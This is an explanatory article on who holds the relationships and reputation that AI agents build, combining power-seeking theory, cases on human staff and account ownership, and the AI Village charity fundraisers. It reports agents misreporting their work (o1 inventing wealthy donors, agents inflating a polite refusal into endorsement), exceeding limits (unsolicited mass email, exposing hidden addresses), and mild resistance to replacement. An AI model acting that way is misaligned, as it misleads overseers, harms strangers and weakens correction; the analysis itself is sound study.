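# Reputation, relationships and followings built by AI agents in public-facing work

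## Social capital and the question of who holds it

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions over time, such as sending email or posting, rather than only answering questions. During 2025 and 2026, people gave such agents work that had long depended on human contacts: raising money, selling, negotiating and arguing a case in public. Besides the proceeds, a person who does this work well gains customers who remember them, donors who trust them and readers who follow them. When an AI agent does the work, it is less clear who holds these relationships.

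A charity might run an AI fundraiser under the name Ada. Ada writes to 500 donors, thanks them, answers their questions and asks for another donation in the autumn. After a year, the donors write back to Ada by name. One reports how her husband's operation went, because Ada had asked about it in March. Then the charity finds a cheaper system and wants to switch. It has the donor list, but it does not know whether the donors give because of the charity or because of their relationship with Ada.

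The charity is the *principal*, the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. Ada is a *persona*, meaning the name, face, voice and manner that an agent shows the public. The agent's words and actions are produced by a *model*, a trained AI system that the charity can change without changing the name. Ada's *reputation* is what others believe about it based on its past conduct, and use to decide whether to deal with it.

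### What social capital is

*Social capital* is what someone can get done because of whom they know, who trusts them and who follows them. The idea comes from sociology, and its boundaries are disputed. *Social Capital in the Creation of Human Capital* (Coleman, 1988) treats it as a resource for action with three forms: obligations, information channels and social norms. If A does B a favour and trusts B to return it, A holds something like a credit slip. In one of Coleman's examples, New York diamond merchants handed each other bags of stones to examine in private, without insurance, because a merchant who swapped a stone would lose family, religious and community ties. Such social capital exists in the relations between people, and organisations can have it too. It does not transfer freely from one purpose to another, so donors who trust Ada about famine relief may ignore its views on mortgages.

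Lin (1999), in *Building a Network Theory of Social Capital*, objected that Coleman had defined social capital by its function, so that a tie counts as capital only when it produces a benefit. Under that definition, nobody could test whether Ada's social capital brings in gifts, because Ada's ties to donors would count as capital only if they did. Lin instead defined social capital as resources in a network that someone can access and uses for a purpose. In Lin's account, Pierre Bourdieu measured social capital by the size of the network and the capital its members possess, so a list of 500 donors would be worth more if one of them chaired a foundation. Lin treated trust as something separate that may help produce social capital. The definition at the start of this passage is looser, because in fundraising and sales the contact and the trust usually develop together.

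### Why an agent might seek influence

Social capital matters for AI safety in two ways. Influence over people helps with many goals, so an agent might seek it. An agent with supporters may also be harder to correct or switch off, whether or not it sought them. For example, every donor who would complain or leave makes Ada harder to replace.

The worry that AI agents will seek power rests on an argument called instrumental convergence, which Stephen Omohundro put forward in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012. Some things, such as money, information and staying in operation, are useful for a very wide range of final goals, so an agent that chooses sensible means to its ends will tend to pursue them whatever its ends are. Most of them are forms of power, so the agent will tend towards *power-seeking*, which means acquiring resources, influence or options because they help with many different goals.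 The argument for catastrophe also assumes that intelligence does not guarantee good goals and that developers cannot be very sure before release that training has removed the tendency. An agent with superhuman abilities could then take power from people and keep it.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) count people as part of the environment that a superintelligent agent would try to control. They argue that an AI that still needed human labour could increase its power by covertly influencing leaders and public opinion, or by paying people to carry out tasks. Contacts and trust would help it do both.

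The most disputed step is from the claim that something is useful to an agent to the claim that the agent will pursue it. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of this step with a proof. The proof considers an agent in a tree of choices and chance events that ends in one of several outcomes. Each strategy yields a lottery, which is a set of probabilities over the outcomes, and L(t) is the set of lotteries available to the agent from position t. Position a gives more power than position b when L(b) is a proper subset of L(a), meaning that every lottery available from b is also available from a, along with at least one more.

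Tarsney represents ignorance of the agent's goals by drawing them at random, with no outcome favoured in advance, no range of goals ruled out, and no chance of complete indifference. The agent takes whichever position has the higher expected utility and tosses a coin if they tie. Position a is never worse than position b, because the best lottery in L(b) is also in L(a), and for some goals position a is strictly better. The agent therefore chooses position a more than half the time. If L(a) extends beyond L(b) in every direction, as extra money might allow, the agent chooses position a with probability 1. Survival roughly fits this pattern, because an agent that no longer runs has only one lottery left.

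Real options rarely nest like this, and Tarsney also proves that no ranking by power can both cover every pair of positions and predict which one an agent with unknown goals is likelier to choose. Suppose there are four outcomes, and an agent can either rule one out, leaving a 1/3 chance of each of the others, or raise one to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that dreads one outcome and is content with the other three should rule it out, for an expected utility of 1 against 5/6. An agent that cares about only one outcome should raise it, for 1/2 against 1/3. Ada's choice between a broad, lukewarm following and one devoted patron could easily be of this sort, in which case the theorem yields no prediction without more information about Ada's goals. Tarsney expects the argument to predict most about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, which a fundraiser with 500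 donors does not have, and relatively little in a world where many parties hold one another in check.

One party's power does not always come at another's expense. The donors' trust in Ada serves both Ada and the charity while they want the same things. It becomes contested when they disagree, as they might well do over whether to replace Ada.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) argues that showing power is useful for most goals does not show that agents will pursue it. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank, even with no risk of getting caught, because he also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. It would take much more to show that agents will pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, and Thorstad finds no good argument for that claim. His formal target is a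 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which shows that most ways of reshuffling an agent's values favour keeping options open. One could reshuffle a kind person's values too, and with enough crimes among the options, most versions would favour harming an old lady over helping her across the street. This does not imply that the kind person nearly became a criminal. Training shapes values in particular directions, and Tarsney grants that he has given no reason to think real agents' goals resemble random ones.

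Thorstad adds that language models understand what people mean. When GPT-4o was told that its sole aim was to cure cancer fast, it still declined to give everyone tumours for research. This is weak evidence, since a model's answer to a hypothetical question may not match what an agent does over months of unsupervised work. The objection as a whole mainly weakens the claim that AI agents would cause a catastrophe. For an AI fundraiser, the relevant claim is much smaller, for example that it would put some effort into making people miss it, or would hold on to a mailing list. People with ordinary scruples do both, and only observation can show whether AI agents do too.

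An agent might also cultivate people without any general tendency to seek power, simply because its reward depends on their approval. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models an AI adviser that can only talk. Let ε be the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. After each message it becomes

ε(next) = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

where η is how strongly the message builds reliance and δ is how fast reliance fades. People who rely on the adviser rate it more highly, so building reliance is an investment. In Oberman's worked example δ is zero, and a reliance-building message costs 0.1 of approval at once. Sent to someone with no reliance yet, it raises ε by 0.01, which brings in 0.01 of extra approval in every later round, with each round counting 5% less than the one before. Fourteen later rounds return about 0.097, just short of the cost. Fifteen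 return about 0.102. The best policy therefore never cultivates reliance in sessions of 15 rounds, and does in sessions of 16.

Oberman describes spending present influence to gain future influence as the adviser's "analogue of resource acquisition". The equation is a deliberate caricature and the approval bonus is an assumption, so the figure of 16 does not predict what would happen in practice. The dependence on memory and relationship length is more believable, and it is a concern for fundraising, where an agent with good notes may write to the same people for years. A developer could add a penalty on the agent's power, or keep relationships short and lose much of their value.

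### Attachment, control and seeking

Three questions about Ada are easy to confuse: whether the donors trust the agent itself, whether the agent can use that trust, and whether the agent sought it.

*Attachment* is the degree to which outsiders' trust is in the agent and would not pass to a replacement or to the principal. *Control* is the practical ability to use an account, contact list or audience and to shut others out of it. Ada's donors could be devoted to it, but Ada has very little control because a member of staff reads every message before it goes out and the charity holds the password. Another agent may have sole access to 50,000 addresses but no attachment to draw on, because their owners do not care who writes to them. Lin draws a similar distinction between resources that exist in a network and resources that someone can reach and use.

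Whether Ada sought the donors' trust depends on its conduct. The charity may have told it to be warm and to remember birthdays, and the donors became devoted as a result. Ada would show signs of seeking trust if it collected contacts it did not need for its task, steered donors away from a human colleague, moved correspondence to an address the charity cannot read, or asked donors to protest against its replacement. Even then, an investigator would have to check whether someone had instructed it to do so. Oberman's adviser is a borderline case. It builds reliance on purpose, in the sense that it does so because reliance wins approval. But approval is a single goal, and power-seeking in the strict sense means gathering influence because it is useful for many goals.

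Attachment, control and seeking require different evidence. Donors' behaviour after a change shows attachment, and passwords and permissions show control. Logs of the agent's actions, compared with its principal's instructions, bear on whether the agent sought either. A devoted following does not prove that an agent schemed for it, and an agent with a blameless record can still hold the only password.

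### Where the relationships sit

A charity that wants to keep Ada's relationships has to know what they depend on. There are four layers.

The *contact record* is the list of names, addresses, past gifts and notes. The charity can copy it in a minute and give it to a new system or a new employee. If Ada wrote down the husband's operation, the copy will include it.

The *account* is the email address, social media profile or payment page through which people reach Ada. Followers are tied to the account, and copying their names into a spreadsheet does not transfer the following. Whoever has the password and recovery details controls the account from day to day, but the platform can close it whatever the charity or the agent wants.

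The persona can continue after everything behind it has been replaced, much as a newspaper can keep the same agony aunt through several writers. If donors are loyal to the persona's name and manner, the charity can keep using both.

The *model* often belongs to another company, which may change or retire it on its own schedule. If the company withdraws the model, the charity loses the model's tone, the way it timed requests for money, and anything it learned from further training on donors' letters. The charity also has no way to keep any donor loyalty that depends on these.

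### Measuring what a replacement loses

Let V be the yearly value of a set of relationships before the principal replaces the agent, and V′ their yearly value afterwards, with the principal keeping all the records. Then

replacement loss = (V − V′) / V

Ada's donors gave $100,000 in the year before the switch. With the same list and notes, the new system brought in $80,000. The replacement loss is ($100,000 − $80,000) / $100,000, or 20%. A loss of zero would mean that the charity kept all of the value, and a negative loss would mean that the new system raised more than Ada did.

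This is not a standard measure, and its weakness is that the fraction gives the size of a drop but not its cause. Some donors stop giving every year whatever happens. Ada may also have been better at the job. If the new system writes duller letters or asks in the wrong month, gifts will fall even among donors who would give just as much to any fundraiser of Ada's ability. A better model would reverse that part of the drop, since it comes from lost skill.

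Changing the model while keeping the name would help separate skill from attachment. Suppose the charity divides its donors at random into three groups. One keeps the old Ada, one gets the new model under Ada's name with the same address and notes, and one gets the new model under a new name. Scaled up to the full donor list, their gifts come to $100,000, $85,000 and $80,000. The $15,000 difference between the first two groups suggests a difference in skill, since donors in both believed they were writing to Ada. The further $5,000 was lost when the name changed too, which suggests attachment to the persona. The usual yearly loss of donors doesn't affect the comparison, since it occurs in all three groups.

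This reading could still be wrong. Donors may notice that Ada sounds different and miss the old manner, in which case part of the $15,000 reflects attachment to the old model. The charity could check by trying both models on people who have never heard from Ada, since any gap among them can only come from a difference in skill. A charity might also reasonably refuse to test a silent swap, because it leaves donors with a false belief about what is writing to them. Employers of human staff have never been able to run such a test, since a new salesperson cannot take over the old one's name and face. What they know about replacement comes from watching what happens when people leave.

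## What happens to relationships when human salespeople and lobbyists leave

When a salesperson resigns, some customers may follow. Marketing researchers call the loyalty behind this *salesperson-owned loyalty*. *Customer Loyalty to Whom?* (Palmatier, Scheer and Steenkamp, 2007) uses the term for a customer's intention to keep up a relationship with a particular salesperson, as distinct from loyalty to the selling firm. It is the closest human counterpart to attachment.

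One study matched business buyers with the salespeople who served them. Where buyers were more loyal to their salesperson, the selling firm's sales grew faster while that person stayed, but the buyers also expected to move more of their purchases if the salesperson joined a competitor. Some of them probably overestimated how much they would move, because changing suppliers takes effort even for a buyer who likes the person who left.

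Whether a firm should encourage such ties depends partly on how often its staff leave. Suppose a salesperson's personal ties bring in an extra $40,000 a year from one buyer, but the buyer would take $120,000 a year in purchases to a rival if the salesperson moved there. If the buyer would return after a year, the ties are worth having as long as the chance that the salesperson leaves in a given year is below one in three. If the buyer would stay away for three years, that chance has to be below one in nine.

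*Unpacking the black box of multifocused customer loyalty* examined 900 pairs of salespeople and customers at Amway in China, where sellers deal with customers directly, and found that loyalty to the seller could strengthen loyalty to the company rather than competing with it. For example, good feelings about the seller spread to the firm, and customers saw the two as a single unit. But these sellers were still with Amway, so the result can't show what customers would do if their seller left.

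### Lobbyists who lose their senator

When a salesperson leaves, the firm loses skill and relationships together. Lobbying offers a way to study the two separately. Lobbyists who once worked for the government account for 56% of the revenue of private lobbying firms, according to figures quoted in Conversable Economist's *Why Lobbyists Get Paid* (2012). Clients might be paying for these lobbyists' expertise or for their access to former colleagues.

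*Revolving door lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) tracked the revenue of lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator and found that it fell by 24% when that senator left office. These lobbyists still had their expertise, but they no longer had a former boss in the Senate. The fall was immediate and lasting, and it was larger when the senator was more senior. An earlier column, *"Revolving Door" Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2010), estimated the loss at $177,000 a year.

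The working paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Value of Political Connections* (2010), reports that the drop was out of line with earlier trends and also appeared in a small group of unexpected departures. This is evidence against the alternative explanation that senators leave when their influence is already fading and their former staff were losing business anyway. It is harder to separate the value of the connection from the value of what a former staffer knows about the senator, such as which arguments work and which aide to call, because both are lost when the senator leaves. The 24% therefore includes both. The remaining 76% came from everything else, including general expertise and contacts with other politicians.

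Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014), in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, looked at which subjects lobbyists work on and used campaign donations to identify their connections to politicians. When a politician moved to a new committee, connected lobbyists tended to move to the new subject too. A lobbyist who sold only expertise in health care would have no reason to follow a politician into defence. The study also found specialists whom politicians of both parties listened to, so expertise had some value, but connections earned a more consistent premium.

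### Client lists and non-solicitation clauses

An employer cannot order customers to stop liking someone who has left. It can restrict what that person does next.

Trade secret law can protect a client list. California's statute, for example, covers information that has economic value because it is not generally known, if the owner makes reasonable efforts to keep it secret. A database of buyers with their prices and renewal dates fits that description better than a list of names that anyone can read online.

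A *non-solicitation clause* bars a former employee from approaching the employer's customers, usually for a fixed period. A *non-compete clause* bars the person from working for a rival or starting one. California refuses to enforce most non-compete clauses. New York enforces a non-compete clause if it is no broader than the employer's legitimate interest requires, does not cause the employee undue hardship and does not harm the public.

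The New York test comes from *BDO Seidman v. Hirshberg* (1999), in which an accounting firm sued a manager who had left with some of its clients. His contract required him to compensate the firm if he served its clients within 18 months of leaving. New York's highest court accepted that an employer may protect client goodwill it has paid to create. But it denied the firm compensation for clients who had come only because the manager recruited them himself, and for clients he had never served at the firm. The employer's claim therefore depends on who built the relationship and at whose expense. The clause does not bind clients, so even a valid one mostly gives the employer time to introduce a replacement.

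### Who owns a work social media account

These rules don't fit followers well. Follower lists are often public, and a former employee who keeps posting can reach followers without approaching them. Glasgow (2024) observes in *2nd Circ. Ruling Will Guide Social Media Account Ownership* that disputes over social media accounts now often accompany lawsuits over non-compete clauses.

An early dispute involved PhoneDog, a mobile phone review website, and Noah Kravitz, one of its reviewers and video bloggers. He posted on Twitter as @PhoneDog_Noah and gained about 17,000 followers. When he left in October 2010, the company asked him to give up the account. He renamed it @noahkravitz and kept using it, and PhoneDog alleged that he used it to promote a competitor. The company sued for $340,000, which it calculated as $2.50 per follower per month for eight months.

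Kravitz replied that Twitter owned the account, that followers are people who can leave whenever they like, and that any value came from his posts and readers' interest in him. PhoneDog compared the followers to a customer list and said they were valuable because they visited its website, which earned money from advertisers.

In *PhoneDog, LLC v. Kravitz* (2011), Magistrate Judge James let PhoneDog proceed with its claims for misuse of trade secrets and for *conversion*, which means wrongfully taking control of someone else's property. Its claims that Kravitz had interfered with its business relationships failed at first because PhoneDog had not explained whom the relationships were with or how he had damaged them. PhoneDog then named its followers, its advertisers and two television networks. In a later order, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted the relationship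 with advertisers as sufficient for the claim of intentional interference.

No court decided who owned the account. The parties settled in 2012, and Kravitz kept the account, which had more than 23,000 followers by then (Insurance Journal, 2012). It evidently still had a large following without the company's name, but the total doesn't show how many of the original 17,000 followers remained.

Hayley Paige Gutman, the defendant in *JLM Couture v. Gutman*, signed a contract in July 2011 to design wedding dresses for JLM Couture and gave the company commercial rights to her name. She opened a Pinterest account that November and an Instagram account the following April, both as @misshayleypaige. She mixed pictures of dresses with posts about her travels and hobbies, which suited JLM's strategy of giving customers a "personal glimpse" of its designers. JLM printed the account name on the dresses'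 tags. Brides sent messages asking about prices and shops, and for a time JLM staff logged in to help answer them.

In November 2019, as talks over a new contract broke down, Gutman changed the Instagram password and did not share the new one. She resigned in December 2020. She had agreed to non-compete, non-solicitation and confidentiality terms, but Carmody's *Who Owns Social Media Accounts* points out that her contract had no term on who owned social media accounts.

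The trial court initially gave JLM control of the accounts based on the contract. In 2022 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, objected that exclusive control "sounds in property, not in contract" (quoted in Loeb & Loeb, 2022). JLM therefore had to show that it owned the accounts. The trial court devised and applied a six-factor test, and again found for JLM.

In January 2024 the Second Circuit rejected that test as well. It held that courts should treat an account like any other property, by finding the original owner and then checking whether ownership ever passed to someone else. If Gutman opened the accounts with her own details and for her own use, they belonged to her, whatever she used them for afterwards. JLM had rights in her name only in trade, so she could still use it on a personal account. The contract also gave JLM the designs, sketches and samples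 she produced at work, but the judges thought an account too different from these to fall under the same clause. JLM might own particular posts without owning the account, and Gutman did not give the accounts away by letting colleagues help run them.

*Courts Still Have No Clue How to Determine Who Owns Social Media* (2024), on Eric Goldman's blog, argues that the ruling offers no method for deciding who owned an account at the start, and that sharing a password with colleagues seems to be a major clue. The first objection is serious because, under this approach, much depends on why someone opened an account, perhaps ten years earlier, when nobody thought the reason worth writing down.

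The case then returned to the trial judge. In *JLM Couture, Inc. v. Gutman*, Swain (2024) found that JLM was unlikely to prove that it had owned the accounts at the start. A friend outside the company had suggested Instagram to Gutman, and she had linked the account to her personal Facebook page. One of her first posts showed belts she had made while working for a JLM competitor. Swain also saw no sign of a later transfer, which Instagram's current terms prohibit anyway. Swain compared using one's own account for work to using a personal email address for work, and concluded that the money JLM had spent on the accounts did not make it their owner.

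Swain left open who owned the goodwill and the contacts with followers. The same order enforced a clause that barred Gutman, for five years after she left, from being publicly identified as the designer of competing goods. Swain reasoned that JLM needed the time to separate its brand from her. The parties settled six days later. Gutman paid $263,000 for the accounts and related intellectual property, according to Dechert's *From Creation to Control* (2024). The settlement also freed her from the non-compete, according to Eric Goldman's blog.

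In 2021, while JLM controlled the disputed accounts, Gutman hinted at a new brand in posts from another account. Followers replied that they were willing to wait until August 2022, when her contract term ended, to buy bridal wear from her. The judge held her in contempt for the posts. Controlling the accounts had not let JLM keep these customers, but they were probably among her keenest fans, so their replies don't show what most followers would have done.

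Courts sometimes side with the company over the individual. In a dispute between the drinks company Bang Energy and its founder, a Florida bankruptcy court ruled that the company owned the Instagram, TikTok and X accounts at issue (Gallick and Rubin, 2024, *Second Circuit Holds That Traditional Principles of Property Law Apply*).

### How far the comparison applies to AI agents

Non-compete and non-solicitation clauses exist because people can take their relationships to another employer. Ada, the charity's AI fundraiser, cannot resign and join a rival, had no personal account before the job, and has no career to protect. If the charity keeps Ada's notes, it has much of what a human fundraiser would have remembered after leaving.

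Ada can still disappear, because the company that provides the model can withdraw it. A firm with 20 salespeople rarely loses them all on the same day, but withdrawing one model could disrupt every relationship that runs through it. If a provider withdrew each model after two years, the yearly chance of losing one would average one in two, above both thresholds in the earlier example. But the loss may be smaller. Palmatier and colleagues asked buyers about a salesperson who had moved to a competitor, where the buyers could follow. Donors usually can't follow a withdrawn model anywhere, although they may still give less or stop giving. Data on salespeople cannot show which difference matters more.

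Copies of one model can work for competing firms at the same time, which a human salesperson would find hard to do. A rival charity could license the model behind Ada and get the same skill and perhaps a recognisable manner, but not Ada's name, account or notes. Skill that every competitor can license gives none of them much of an advantage, so the relationships would matter more.

The notes are safe only if they stay with the charity. If the provider trained a shared model on donors' letters, some of what Ada had learned could reach a copy working for the rival. A non-solicitation clause would not help because there would be no former employee to bind, so the charity would have to rely on its contract with the provider.

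The Second Circuit's approach to Ada's accounts would begin with who opened them. An AI system cannot own property under current law, so the dispute would be between people and organisations. The charity might have opened the accounts, or the company that sold it the software, or an employee who used a personal email address because it was quicker. That employee could later have a claim much like Gutman's, even if Ada wrote every post.

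The lobbying result needs less adjustment to apply to AI agents. If Ada's best contact at a foundation retires, the relationship loses its value whether a person or an AI agent maintained it, and a better model will not restore that value.

A salesperson whose customers would follow them to a new employer can also use the threat of leaving to bargain for a raise, but an agent that cannot leave has no such threat to make. Any leverage the agent has against being replaced must come from what its customers would do on their own, or from its control of the accounts the charity uses to reach them.

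## AI Village: language models raising money for charity

On 2 April 2025, in a project called AI Village, the non-profit Sage asked four AI agents to choose a charity and raise as much money for it as possible, a job much like Ada's. Sage replaced three of the four agents before the fundraiser ended. It published what the agents wrote and did, so outsiders can trace what happened to the agents' contacts.

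Daniel Kokotajlo had proposed giving 100 agents a computer each and streaming the result. Sage started with four agents: Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o. Each had its own computer with internet access, and they shared a group chat that anyone watching online could join.

According to Binksmith's *How the AI Village works*, the model receives a screenshot and replies with an action, such as a click. Sage's server carries out the action and sends back a new screenshot. The agent's recent history would eventually outgrow what the model can read at once, so about every 40 actions the agent writes notes on what it will need later and starts a fresh session. It shortens the notes when they get too long. Sage also gives each agent its own Google account with an email address.

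### The 2025 fundraiser

The agents chose Helen Keller International, which provides vitamin A supplements to children, and later added the Malaria Consortium. Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap* reports that they raised $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for the Malaria Consortium over 30 days, working about two hours a day. Their final appeal, *Last Chance to Make a Difference!*, listed 17 supporters for Helen Keller International and 9 for the Malaria Consortium, and gave a combined goal of $7,000.

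Claude 3.7 Sonnet did most of the work that reached the public. It set up the first donation page on JustGiving, opened a Twitter account and posted regularly, answered questions from the public, sent a press release and wrote a post for the EA Forum, a discussion site for people interested in effective altruism. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to set up a JustGiving page at the same time but failed. GPT-4o kept pausing itself for reasons Sage never worked out.

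Claude 3.7 Sonnet also decided to thank the donors by email, since thanks tend to bring in further gifts. It wrote the message and then made up an address to send it to. A human had to explain that the address did not exist. The agent had no way to write to the donors, which is how a human fundraiser would start a relationship with them.

*Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, published on Sage's website AI Digest, reproduces the donor list from that model's notes. The list gives screen names, amounts and comments, such as "Good job Claude!" from someone who had given €50. Although the agents had donation pages and a Twitter account in their own names, they therefore had no contact record they could use to ask donors again.

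### The Reddit account

The agents divided social media platforms among themselves, and o1 took Reddit. It planned to collect *karma*, a score based on other users' votes, by commenting on other people's posts, so that it could later post the fundraiser in relevant forums. This is a slow way to earn a reputation, and o1 was bad at it. According to AI Digest's *o1*, a profile that another AI model wrote and that may contain errors, o1 needed five attempts to publish one comment. The comment began "I am o1", so o1 was open about being an AI.

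Reddit suspended o1 for being a bot before o1 could post about the fundraiser. Karma cannot be transferred between accounts, so the little karma o1 had became useless. Shortly afterwards, Sage replaced o1 with o3, a more capable OpenAI model. There was nothing on Reddit for o3 to take over, and it made images and a donation tracker instead.

The same profile reports that when Binksmith, one of Sage's founders, asked o1 about its "major donors", it described three philanthropists and a family foundation. When pressed, it wrote that it could not confirm their identities yet. None of the four existed, but an employer who believed o1 would have thought that replacing it meant losing four wealthy supporters. A principal therefore needs a way to check an agent's contacts without relying on the agent's own account.

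### What passed to the successors

Four replacements matter for the fundraising. The dates for 2025 come from AI Digest's timeline.

| Agent | Left | Successor | What it had been doing | What happened to that work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15 April 2025 | GPT-4.1 | Very little | GPT-4.1 started on a Twitter account, gave up, and wrote documents that mostly went unused |
| o1 | 16 April 2025 | o3 | Reddit, emails to the press | The Reddit effort ended; o3 made images |
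| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 April 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Donor tracking, a press release | Gemini worked mainly on sharing files |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 18 February 2026 | No single successor | Twitter account, donation pages | Other agents ran the 2026 campaign with new accounts and a new page |

The 2025 successors mostly found new work instead of taking over their predecessors'. They also had their own email addresses. AI Digest's *o3* shows that o3 wrote from o3@agentvillage.org. A journalist who replied late to one of o1's emails would have been writing to an agent that was no longer running. An ordinary charity avoids this by using an address for the role, such as press@, which it can pass to whoever does the job next.

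These three replacements probably did little harm to the campaign. When o1 left, it had recorded a total of $400. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recorded $1,678 on 23 April, so about two thirds of the final sum came in during the week after o1's departure. These figures are rough, since the amounts Claude 3.5 Sonnet recorded for each of the two charities add up to about $1,704. Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept the donation pages and the active Twitter account throughout, so the departures changed almost nothing that donors dealt with.

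Giving slowed after Claude 3.5 Sonnet left, with about $300 arriving in the last 16 days. Nothing suggests that donors gave less because they missed it. People who followed the project closely may have already given.

Someone had earlier asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet whether it wanted an upgrade to the newer model. It declined, and one of its reasons was that the team had "established effective working relationships". Sage replaced it anyway. In its last recorded sessions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still checking the donation totals "before transition". This is at most weak evidence of an agent seeking to keep its position, because it mentioned the relationships only when asked and apparently did nothing to prevent the change.

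Only Claude 3.7 Sonnet's departure could have meant losing a following. Its Twitter account had 177 followers by late April 2025 and eventually hundreds. AI Digest's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet* lists its lengthy preparations for retirement, including a farewell letter, a collection of lessons from its 293 days, an assessment of what knowledge it had transferred and a template for future retirements, but does not mention a handover of the followers. GPT-5.4 got barely 10 followers when it promoted the next fundraiser on Twitter that spring.

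The agents that ran the second campaign did not even know how much the first had raised. For weeks they thought the 2025 total was $232, a figure they had found on one agent's page, and they celebrated beating it. Binksmith had to tell them that the real total was about $2,000. Kozobarich, who followed the project as an outside observer, found in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that the agents habitually write many handover notes and histories but rarely go back to them.

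The measure of replacement loss assumes that all records are kept. Sage did keep them, but they help a successor only if it reads them. An agent can also lose track of an account without being replaced. Binksmith reports that an agent will sometimes drop its Twitter account from its notes and never post again.

### The thank-you emails of December 2025

The agents could also damage their reputation with people who had never heard of them. Late in 2025, four Claude agents sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists in two weeks. Most of the emails contained errors or made-up information. Many never arrived because the agents had invented most of the addresses.

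Some of the agents' false claims were about their standing with others. They offered the charity Heifer International a website they had built to check whether people qualified for benefits, and received a polite, probably automatic refusal. According to Kozobarich, the agents recorded this as a sign of approval and repeated that claim in later messages. By the end they were telling other organisations that Heifer's teams used the tool to check more than 100 million people.

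On 22 December, Sage gave the agents a new goal of performing random acts of kindness, which would count only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated them. The agents decided to send thank-you emails, and sent hundreds. According to AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), Claude Opus 4.5 found that adding ".patch" to the web address of a code change on GitHub reveals the programmer's email address, even if their profile hides it. The agents checked carefully that each message had gone out, but paid much less attention to whether the recipient wanted it.

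Rob Pike, who helped create the Go programming language and the UTF-8 text standard, received one of the emails on Christmas Day. It praised his career in six paragraphs and was signed "Claude Opus 4.5, AI Village". Pike responded in a public post that he could not remember when he had last been so angry. Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, also received an email and replied with one word, "Stop." The programmer Dan Abramov asked the agents to tell the whole village that spamming people was not a kindness.

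Willison (2025) reconstructed the episode from the project's logs in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*. He objected less to the agents' mistakes than to Sage letting them write to strangers without human review. He also criticised the signature, which used the model's name. Some people blamed Anthropic, which makes Claude but had no part in the experiment. An agent that uses its model's name can therefore damage the reputation of a company that doesn't know what the agent is doing.

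The reaction led Sage to add a rule against unsolicited email to the agents' standing instructions on 26 December and post it in the chat. Binksmith told Willison that the reasons were Pike's experience and the unexpectedly negative response from others, and conceded that Sage should probably have acted when the agents were emailing charities earlier. AI Digest's summary, also AI-written, wrongly says that the agents found van Rossum's complaint at 18:10 on 25 December, before the ban. According to the logs, they didn't email him until about 18:28 that day. One agent's comment that the complaints justified "Adam's new policy" also suggests that the agents read them only after Binksmith had stepped in.

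Sage later replaced the ban with a permission system. The agents must ask before they contact a person or post on a site meant for humans, and Sage approves a request only if the message would be of substantial value to the recipient. Binksmith explains that agents often overestimated or ignored that value. The agents may still answer people who write to them first, and may contact other AI agents freely.

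The agents did stop when told, but Sage's control over their contact with outsiders depended partly on their following the rule, as well as on its ownership of their accounts. Willison pointed out that even if Sage took away their Google accounts, an agent with an unrestricted browser could open a free email account elsewhere.

### The anniversary campaign

In April 2026 the agents raised money again, this time for Doctors Without Borders (MSF). They collected $510 from 17 donors, against a goal of $5,000, according to AI Digest. Of this, $505 came from 16 supporters of a fundraiser by "Claude Opus 46 Model", according to the page *Doctors Without Borders/Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF)* on the donation site Every.org. The other $5 probably came through MSF's own donation site, which the agents also advertised.

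The agents appeared in public under their models' names. On the EA Forum, Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) introduced itself as part of a group of AI agents and asked for donations. Gemini 3.1 Pro (bot) (2026) posted updates there when donations stood at $65 and $115, and readers appear to have voted both down. Someone replied with a link to the forum's rules and a warning that promotional comments might count as spam.

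Gemini 3.1 Pro also had a blog on DEV, a site for programmers. In *$320 Raised for MSF! An Update from the AI Village* (gemini-3-1-pro, 2026), it told readers that the agents could not approach people without permission, were waiting for answers to several requests, and never handled the money. The agents deliberately stressed the last point in their campaign because they worried that nobody would trust an appeal run by AI. They adopted the motto "Verify the rails, not the custodians", meaning that donors should check the payment route and need not trust the agents. Kozobarich thinks they overdid it, spending more effort on proofs of honesty than on reaching people who might give.

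Much of their promotion went to other AI agents, which they could contact without approval. In an earlier post, *WE DID IT! $232 Benchmark Crushed*, gemini-3-1-pro asked fellow agents to keep "telling your humans to donate". On ClawPrint, a small blogging site for AI agents, Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments. An audience like this can look enormous in a progress report but include almost no one who could donate.

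### Why people gave

The second campaign raised 74% less than the first, although its models were far more capable. The charity, the public's access to the agents and the rules on outreach had also changed, so the drop cannot be used to measure replacement loss or to conclude that most of the value left with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Tekofsky (2026) says in *More capable AI, less money raised* that people watching the agents were the main source of donations in 2025, and that fewer were excited to follow along a year later. Sage had closed the chat to the public in August 2025. An AI-run fundraiser was also no longer a novelty, since many people by then used AI agents at work. The average gift fell from about $76 to $30, more steeply than the number of supporters, which fell from 26 to 17. This fits Tekofsky's explanation, but with so few donors, a couple of generous ones could account for much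 of the difference.

Donors' comments also suggest that they were paying for the experiment. On the Every.org page *AI Village Turns 1* (claude.opus.46.model, 2026), one donor called the agents "precious", another wrote them a poem and a third called them "trailblazers of a great experiment". Two mentioned the cause as well. Donors who comment are probably fonder of the agents than those who don't, so the comments overstate how much the experiment motivated donors overall, but they are consistent with Tekofsky's account.

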